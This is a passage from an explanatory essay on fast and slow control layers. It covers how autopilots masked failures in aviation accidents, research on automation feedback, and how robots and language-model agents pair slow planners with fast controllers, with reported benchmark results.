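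Early in the hold, the captain had remarked on how high the nose was, and the pilots had extended the wing flaps to bring it down. Most of the ridge grew after that. When they retracted the flaps during a descent, the autopilot raised the nose again. As the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed 5 degrees, the airflow separated from the wing near the right aileron. Air pressure normally pushes an aileron back towards its neutral position, but now it pushed the ailerons away from it. They moved faster than 3.6 degrees a second, the limit at which the autopilot disconnects automatically, and within a quarter of a second of the disconnection they had moved as far as they could. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later.

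The crew knew about the ice, and the first officer mentioned it about two minutes before the aircraft rolled. But they could not see the ridge and had no reliable way to judge the size of the water drops. The stall warning didn't help either, because even in its setting for icy conditions it sounded only above an angle of attack of 11 degrees, more than twice the angle at which the ailerons moved by themselves.

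This accident fits the pattern of masked failure less well than Flight 006 does. The NTSB describes a sudden reversal rather than a gradual increase in the autopilot's effort, so a display of that effort might have shown nothing unusual until the last second. The safety margin had shrunk unnoticed, partly because the flaps kept the wing at a low angle while the ice was growing.

The investigators judged that the crew had acted in line with their training, and put the main blame on others. They found that the manufacturer, ATR, had not fully told airlines what it knew about how the aircraft behaved in freezing rain. They also blamed the French aviation authority for weak oversight and for failing to pass information to its American counterpart, and said the American authority's own icing rules and oversight had contributed.

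BEA (2022), the French accident investigation bureau, disagreed in published comments. It argued that the crew's failure to leave known icing conditions led directly to the accident, and that crews had been warned that the autopilot could disconnect and the aircraft roll. The American investigators considered the manufacturer's warnings too vague to be useful. BEA accepted that the manufacturer, the regulators and the investigators had all failed to foresee how ice could reverse the ailerons, so the crew can hardly have been expected to foresee it. But a crew can decide to leave icing without knowing exactly what it might do, so whether they should have left sooner remains an open question.

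### Is automation the problem?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blames poor feedback, rather than automation itself, for cases like Flight 006. He imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would have been just as free of the work of flying, but would have known that something was wrong.

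A fuel leak that a crew reported in 1987 shows how little feedback may be enough to reveal a hidden problem. The autopilot was offsetting the growing imbalance between the wings, and nobody noticed. Then the flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge, which prompted the captain to look around the cockpit. He saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the pilots switched the autopilot off, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance and began to roll.

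Norman also describes a 1979 crash in which automation played no part. The first officer called out warnings during a landing approach, and the captain didn't answer. His silence seemed normal because he rarely answered, but this time he was incapacitated and may already have been dead. The case supports the claim that silence is dangerous whether a person or an automatic system is flying. It also weakens the thought experiment, since a human first officer may not speak up and a captain may not respond. On Flight 006, the first officer did tell the captain about the falling airspeed and the bank.

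Norman and the investigators also differ on whether the crew of Flight 006 had time to react, but both can be right because they count from different moments. Norman writes that the crew had too little time once the autopilot reached its limit, while the NTSB thought they had more than enough after the engine lost power. The autopilot took about two and a half minutes to reach its limit, and the captain switched it off about a minute later. Feedback about the autopilot's effort would have been most useful in those first two and a half minutes, when the instruments the captain was watching showed little wrong apart from the airspeed.

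Before either accident, Lisanne Bainbridge had warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that operators notice a trend only when it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems monitor what they control for unusual movements, and that they "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse. Flight 4184 shows a limit to the second recommendation, because its autopilot failed obviously, with an alarm, but far too late to help.

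Bainbridge also gives reasons to doubt that feedback is enough. Even motivated people can stay attentive to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Their manual skills fade while a machine does the work, although a failure is likely to demand more skill than usual. Someone who takes over also needs time to learn what state the system is in. At some industrial plants, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If Bainbridge is right, a crew might understand a warning and still be unable to act on it in time.

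David Woods and Matthieu Branlat extended the idea to organisations in 2011. They use the medical term *decompensation* for a system exhausting its capacity to adapt because problems grow faster than it can respond. A hospital that copes with extra patients by calling in staff and opening spare beds might keep waiting times normal until it has no spare staff or beds left. Waiting times would then rise sharply, even if patients kept arriving at the same rate. They add that, besides force, the reserve can be people, money or time, which are harder to measure than the angle of a control wheel.

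### Earlier warnings and false alarms

A designer can make the fast layer report its effort, report how much margin it has left, or hand over control before it reaches its limit. The table applies these options to the earlier example, in which the limit is 10 units and the disturbance grows by 1 unit a minute.

| Rule | When it acts | What causes false alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
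| Warn when effort reaches 5 units | Minute 5 | A strong but steady disturbance | A fall in the limit itself |
| Warn when four minutes or less remain | Minute 6 | A gust that looks like a trend | A limit that nobody knows about |
| Hand over when effort reaches 8 units | Minute 8 | A disturbance that peaks between 8 and 10 | A sudden failure |

An effort warning is the simplest option, but a constant crosswind of 6 units would trigger it for the whole journey, even though the fast layer could correct for that wind indefinitely. Norman's version avoids some of these false alarms by comparing the autopilot's current effort with its effort when the pilot first engaged it.

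Estimating the time left is more useful to a planner but more sensitive to noise. Suppose effort is 3 at minute 3, and at minute 4 a passing gust raises it to 6 instead of 4. Effort then seems to be growing by 3 units a minute, so the formula gives (10 − 6)/3, or about 1.3 minutes, when 6 minutes actually remain. Averaging over several minutes would prevent this false alarm but would also delay a real alarm. The estimate also depends on knowing the limit. On Flight 4184, the stall warning measured the margin to an angle that the aircraft could no longer safely reach.

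Handing over early makes each false alarm more disruptive, because it interrupts a controller that is still working. If effort reaches 8 units on 100 flights but the disturbance later exceeds 10 on only five of them, 95 of the handovers were unnecessary. The handover can also do harm if the correction stops when the fast layer disengages, as it did on Flight 006. A safer design would hold the last correction in place until the planner or pilot has taken over.

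It therefore makes sense to display the correcting layer's effort continuously, sound a warning only when time is running short, and hand over control only when the planner is ready. But we can't tell from either accident whether such a system would have worked, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to present this kind of feedback well. He and Bainbridge both warned against just adding alarms, because operators have trouble telling which ones matter when many are unreliable.

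### When the higher goals fail first

In masked failure, the fast layer runs out of capacity while the plan stays in place. Goekoop and de Kleijn (2021), in *How higher goals are constructed and collapse under stress*, propose that severe and prolonged stress has the opposite effect in living things. They describe an organism as a stack of control systems much like Powers's, and argue that stress breaks it down from the top. The organism loses long-term, social and moral goals first, so its behaviour increasingly serves short-term and selfish ones. A person in this state might still drive, cook and answer messages competently while no longer pursuing the aims those activities used to serve.

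Goekoop and de Kleijn also predict that disorder in the control system rises during such a collapse, which could give early warning of illness or death. If they are right, disorder would be useful, like effort, because it would change before the failure was complete. They identify this collapse as a common factor in all episodic mental disorders.

The evidence doesn't yet support such broad claims. The paper is a work of theory that combines findings from biology, network science and machine learning, and it ends by suggesting ways to test its hypothesis. The pattern it predicts also has a simpler explanation. A person with little time or energy may sensibly put off distant goals to deal with urgent ones, which would be a decision by the slow layer rather than a sign of its collapse.

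Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making a long-term goal easy to pursue. Someone who had postponed it to save effort should resume it, while someone whose higher goals had collapsed should not. The experiment described earlier, which found no shift towards habit after acute stress, doesn't settle the question, because the hypothesis concerns prolonged stress and a person can lose long-term goals without falling back on habit. The captain of Flight 006 also lost track of the wider task as he concentrated on his airspeed, but this happened within minutes, and distraction is enough to explain it.

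## How have robots and AI agents been built on this split?

Robot designers began using separate slow and fast layers after running into problems. Their first robots planned every movement before making it, and some later ones didn't plan at all. Many recent robots pair a large, slow neural network with a small, fast one. Researchers have tried the same pairing in AI agents that play games, but the latest results suggest that one well-trained model may do better.

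### Robots that stopped to plan

Early mobile robots such as Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, worked in a cycle called *sense-plan-act*. The robot used its sensors to build a description of its surroundings, searched for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and then carried them out.

Searching for a plan takes a long time because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. A robot that can choose among ten actions has ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a computer checking a million a second would need almost three hours to check them all. In that time, someone might move a chair the robot was planning to go around. Clever search methods skip most of the plans, but Bryson notes in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that researchers had shown, by experiment and by proof, that this kind of planning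 was intractable without major changes.

### Removing the central plan

In 1986, Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed the *subsumption architecture*, which has no central planner. Each layer links sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer might avoid obstacles, the next wander, and the one above explore. All the layers run at once, and a higher layer takes over by blocking a lower layer's output or replacing its input. New messages between the parts overwrite any unread ones, so the robot acts on recent information.

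These layers divide the work by behaviour rather than timescale. A higher layer doesn't have to be slower than a lower one, and it doesn't give the lower one a set point to hold. The design needs very little computation, and Brooks's laboratory used it in a six-legged walking robot and in another robot that collected soda cans.

Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again has little need to remember. This works less well when something important is out of sight. For example, a robot that heads for a light and turns away from walls can go back and forth in a dead end indefinitely, because it has no record of having been there. Designers also found it harder to decide which layers should override others as the number of behaviours grew.

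### A sequencer between plans and reflexes

Other researchers kept the planner but took it out of the fast loop. Each of James Firby's *reactive action packages* (1987) contains several methods for doing one task and a test of whether the task is done. If a robot reaches for a cup and the test fails, it can try another method, such as moving closer first, without a new plan.

Erann Gat's ATLANTIS, from 1991, is one of the best-known *three-layer* designs. The bottom layer runs feedback loops, such as following a wall. The middle layer, or *sequencer*, chooses which loops to run and switches when one finishes or fails. The top layer does slow calculations, such as finding a route. The sequencer requests a plan when it needs one, keeps the robot going in the meantime, and uses the result as advice.

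The sequencer handles problems that are too complicated for a reflex and too urgent for a planner. A wall-following loop can't respond sensibly to a closed door, and a planner that needs a minute to find another route would leave the robot waiting there. A sequencer can try the next door almost at once, but only because a designer specified that alternative in advance.

### The cost of watching everything

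Bryson argued that keeping every part of a robot's control system active all the time might not be worth the added complexity. Many supporters of reactive robots thought it was necessary, because an inactive part could miss something important. Bryson accepted that an agent that ignores some information may miss opportunities, but argued that its controller is much simpler and so more likely to be a good one.

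Bryson tested this with a simulated animal that Toby Tyrrell had created to compare controllers. The animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

In Tyrrell's best controller, all the parts run in parallel and add their support for different actions. The animal takes the action with the most total support, which can be a compromise that serves several goals. Bryson's controller, Edmund, goes through a ranked list of drives at every step and acts on the highest one that applies. Fleeing comes first and mating second. Looking around for predators also ranks high, but after each look Edmund skips it for at least five steps so that the animal can do something else.

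The table shows the average number of matings in four versions of the animal's world, with normal and scarce food.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Tyrrell's controller, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's controller, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation and memory | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
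| Less reliable movement, different energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund did better than Tyrrell's controller in three of the four worlds. With normal food, its overall advantage was too small to be statistically significant, but with scarce food it mated about 37 per cent more often on average. It was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds to set compared with 264 weights.

The results with normal food probably overstate how well Edmund performs. Bryson knew the scores to beat, ran 4,400 trials with random thresholds to find good ones, and changed the design again after it lost in the fourth world. The scarce-food worlds are a fairer test because Bryson reports no tuning for them.

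Bryson wrote Edmund's priorities and action sequences by hand, so Edmund doesn't search for plans. Its success is better evidence for a middle layer like Firby's, which handles one task at a time but allows urgent interruptions, than for a slow planner above that layer.

### A large slow model and a small fast one

A designer can't write down priorities and alternatives for every object in every home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes the biggest challenge in robotics as generalisation, meaning doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. *Vision-language models*, large neural networks trained on images and text, can interpret a wide range of scenes and instructions. A *vision-language-action model* extends such a model to control a robot.

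Figure's *Helix* explains that vision-language models are general but too slow to control a robot directly, while the networks that usually control robot hands are fast but limited to the tasks they were trained on. Helix combines one of each to control a humanoid robot's upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends the design to the whole body and adds a third network for balance. The sizes given below for the slow and fast models, and the slow model's rate, are those of the first Helix.

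| Part | Parameters | Updates per second | What it receives | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model | 7 billion | 7–9 | Camera images, the robot's state and an instruction in words | A list of numbers representing the task |
| Fast policy | 80 million | 200 | That list, camera images, joint positions and, in Helix 02, touch | Target positions for the joints |
| Balance controller (Helix 02 only) | 10 million | 1,000 | Joint positions and the motion of the body | Commands to the motors |

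The slow layer here supplies general knowledge more than foresight, unlike the cyclist's. It updates almost as often as the Apollo lunar module's autopilot, which was that craft's fast layer.

The list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, differs from a usual set point because the numbers got their meaning through training, not from an engineer. Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of movements by human operators, adjusting the slow model according to the errors in the fast policy's output. Because the recorded movements stay the same as the networks improve, this training avoids the outdated records that cause trouble in hierarchical reinforcement learning. The fast policy also has its own view of the scene, so if someone moves a cup that the robot is reaching for, the policy can follow the cup without waiting for a new vector.

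The vector is always slightly out of date. If the slow model runs eight times a second and needs the whole interval to process an image, each vector is an eighth of a second old when it arrives and a quarter of a second old when the next one replaces it. Figure built the expected delay into the training data to prepare the fast policy for this.

The split reduces the computing needed, which matters because both networks run on low-power chips inside the robot. A rough measure of the computing is each network's parameters multiplied by its updates per second. This gives 7 billion × 8 = 56 billion for the slow model and 80 million × 200 = 16 billion for the fast policy, or 72 billion in total. Running the slow model 200 times a second would come to 1,400 billion, about 19 times as much.

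### What the robots have done

Figure reports that robots with the first Helix picked up thousands of household objects they had not encountered in training, but gives no success rate. Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions without human help. This is impressive because a long task gives the robot more chances to fail. If each action succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the robot could not recover from a failure, it would complete all 61 only 54 per cent of the time. But we can't tell from one successful run how often the robot fails. Figure also gives no guaranteed limit on the balance controller's errors, the kind of limit a safety filter relies on.

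Helix 2.5, from September 2026, had a more demanding test. *Figure Rented 30 Homes* (2026), from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Figure sent robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, tasks they had learned elsewhere. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person. The success rate was 9 per cent for a model trained only on the three tasks, and 56 per cent for one that had first learned from a large collection of human behaviour. Both models had the same architecture, so the difference shows the value of the extra training, not of having separate layers.

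NVIDIA describes its GR00T N1 robot model as a dual-system design inspired by human cognition. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* reports that the model outperformed leading imitation-learning models in simulations of several kinds of robot. Its training data included human videos, real and simulated robot movements, and synthetic data, so we can't tell from this result how much the dual-system design contributed.

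Developers also disagree about how closely to connect the parts. In *LeVERB* (2025), a slow model interprets images and instructions and sends a latent vector to a fast controller for a humanoid's whole body. The controller sends nothing back, but the slow model can observe the results through its cameras. The developers train the two parts separately, so they don't have to generate realistic images while the fast controller learns to move. Helix's joint training is more demanding, but it lets the slow model learn to adapt its output to the fast controller. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes FiS, a design that puts the slow and fast systems into a single network.

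### Correcting a movement that has already begun

A slow model can control a fast robot without a second, faster model if it outputs a sequence of movements each time it runs. Engineers call this sequence an *action chunk*. A model that runs eight times a second can produce 200 movements a second by outputting 25 each time.

The drawback is that the robot may not react to anything new until the next chunk. Suppose the model takes a tenth of a second to calculate a chunk and observes the scene again only when the current chunk should end. If a parcel slips just after an observation, the robot could take up to the length of the chunk plus a tenth of a second to respond. For a half-second chunk, that is 0.6 seconds, during which a conveyor belt moving at half a metre a second carries the parcel 30 centimetres. With a chunk of an eighth of a second, the delay is at most 0.225 seconds and the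 parcel moves about 11 centimetres.

Very short chunks cause other problems, as Figure's *Scaling Helix* explains. The robots turn parcels so that their barcodes face a scanner. An early version of the fast policy often paused for a long time because it had no information about how long it had been in the same position. If people had paused at that point in the demonstrations, the image would have stayed the same throughout, so the policy could keep choosing to stay still. Longer chunks would have carried the robot through the pause but made it slower to react.

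Figure instead gave the policy recent images, the robot's recent positions, and information about force. The past positions keep each chunk of actions consistent with the next, so the policy can replan more often without losing track of the movement. The robot can then change course partway through if a parcel shifts or a grasp misses.

With these additions, the robot averaged 4.31 seconds per parcel and turned about 94 per cent of barcodes the right way. A larger version of the network cut the time to 4.05 seconds, with a success rate above 92 per cent. Figure describes the benefits of the position record and the force information together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from quicker corrections.

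*Hume* (2025) uses a second network to correct chunks. Its slow part proposes several long chunks, estimates the value of each and picks the best. The fast part takes a short segment of the chosen chunk and adjusts it using the latest camera image and the robot's current state. If a cup has moved two centimetres since the slow part's last image, the fast part can shift the end of the reach, but the robot probably needs a new chunk if the cup has fallen on the floor.

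A lower-level controller can also correct the chunk. In Helix 02, the balance controller updates five times for every set of joint targets, so it can respond to a push before the fast policy changes the targets. But it has no camera, so it can't detect that a cup has moved.

### Agents in a world that doesn't wait

Language models face the same problem in a changing world, because reasoning takes time. Most tests pause the world until the model answers, so the delay has no effect. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents three games that keep running while the model reasons. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake to food before the food disappears, without hitting anything. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner who acts independently.

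Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The games moved forward one step each time the model produced a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model had not chosen an action by then, the game used a default, such as continuing in the same direction. Counting tokens makes the results independent of the computer's speed.

Wen and colleagues compared three game-playing agents. The quick responder used DeepSeek's V3 model, which answers without long reasoning, to choose an action at every step. The slow planner used DeepSeek's R1, which can reason through several steps of the game before producing a plan. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Its planner reasoned without interruption. Towards the end of each step, its quick responder chose an action based on the latest state of the game and the planner's unfinished reasoning.

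Scores ran from 0 to 1. At 8,000 tokens a step, the quick responder's average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In games of medium difficulty, cutting the tokens per step from 32,000 to 4,000 lowered the planner's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. AgileThinker, which combines the two, had no advantage over the quick responder in easy games or over the planner when there was plenty of time. This resembles the cycling model, in which a second, different pathway helps only when the task needs both speed and precision.

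The mistakes also fit this explanation. In one game of Snake, the quick responder steered the snake towards the nearest food and into a trap. The planner detected the trap but was working from an old position, so its plan could send the snake into a wall. AgileThinker's quick half used the planner's warning and the current position to choose a safer route.

The researchers repeated the comparison with real time in place of tokens:

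| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick responder | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Slow planner | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Each step of these games lasted six minutes because the models produced only about 21 tokens a second. The experiment shows how to combine two speeds of reasoning, but both speeds were far too slow for driving a car.

The comparison also gave all three agents the same time but not the same computing. In a step of 8,000 tokens, AgileThinker's planner could use all 8,000, and at the settings that worked best its quick responder used up to 2,000 more in Snake and Overcooked (25 per cent more than the planner alone) or 5,000 more in Freeway (63 per cent). The extra computing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a planner working from an old position can't get newer information by reasoning for longer.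 But the experiment doesn't show that two models are the best use of the same computing power.

### One model trained against the clock

A single model might also learn when to stop reasoning and act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on versions of Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger that allowed only 50 to 400 tokens per step.

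The training differed from the usual method in three ways. First, the games kept moving while the model reasoned, so it could learn that delays hurt its play. Second, the model received each new state of the game as it occurred, even mid-reasoning. Third, the games started slowly, at 1,600 tokens a step, and sped up in stages to 50, with each stage allowing about a fifth fewer tokens per step than the one before.

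Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in Snake. A model trained in games that waited earned an average reward of about 0.07 out of a maximum of 1. Training in moving games raised the average to 0.55, adding new states during reasoning raised it to 0.65, and gradually speeding up the games raised it to 0.82.

They also tested the agents on a task outside their training, in which the frog had to cross the road and come back. The table shows how often three of them succeeded. One had trained in games that waited for it to act, and another had trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning, which forced it to act at every step.

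| Tokens per step | Trained in games that waited | Trained with a fixed limit | Trained with all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The first agent failed only when it took too long and a car hit it. The second never ran out of time but often moved in front of a car. At the highest speed, the third failed in 19 per cent of games because it took too long and in about 12 per cent because it made a bad move. It had learned to vary how long it reasoned, whereas the spaceship agent described earlier switched strategy at a threshold that its designers had set.

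The researchers also built a version of AgileThinker from the same starting model. On the new tasks in both games, it earned an average of 18 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 83 per cent for the single model with all three changes. AgileThinker ran two streams of reasoning at once, so extra computing can't explain the single model's advantage.

The result is still not a fair test of a one-part agent against a two-part agent. AgileThinker used a model that had trained only in games that waited for each move, and training in games that kept moving produced most of the improvement in Snake. AgileThinker also had much less time than in the original study. A whole step here allowed at most 400 tokens, while Wen and colleagues found in that study that 500 were too few for the quick responder alone. A better comparison would train a two-part agent under the same time pressure and give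 it the same total computing as the one-part agent.

The training method may also be hard to use outside a simulator, because nobody can slow down the physical world while a robot learns. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games, so their result may not apply to larger models or to robots.

A single model may still have two layers if each layer is defined by its function. The trained agent sometimes acts quickly and sometimes reasons for longer, and the FiS robot model puts a slow and a fast system into one network. Both designs show that planning and correction don't need separate models, though they may still need separate mechanisms.
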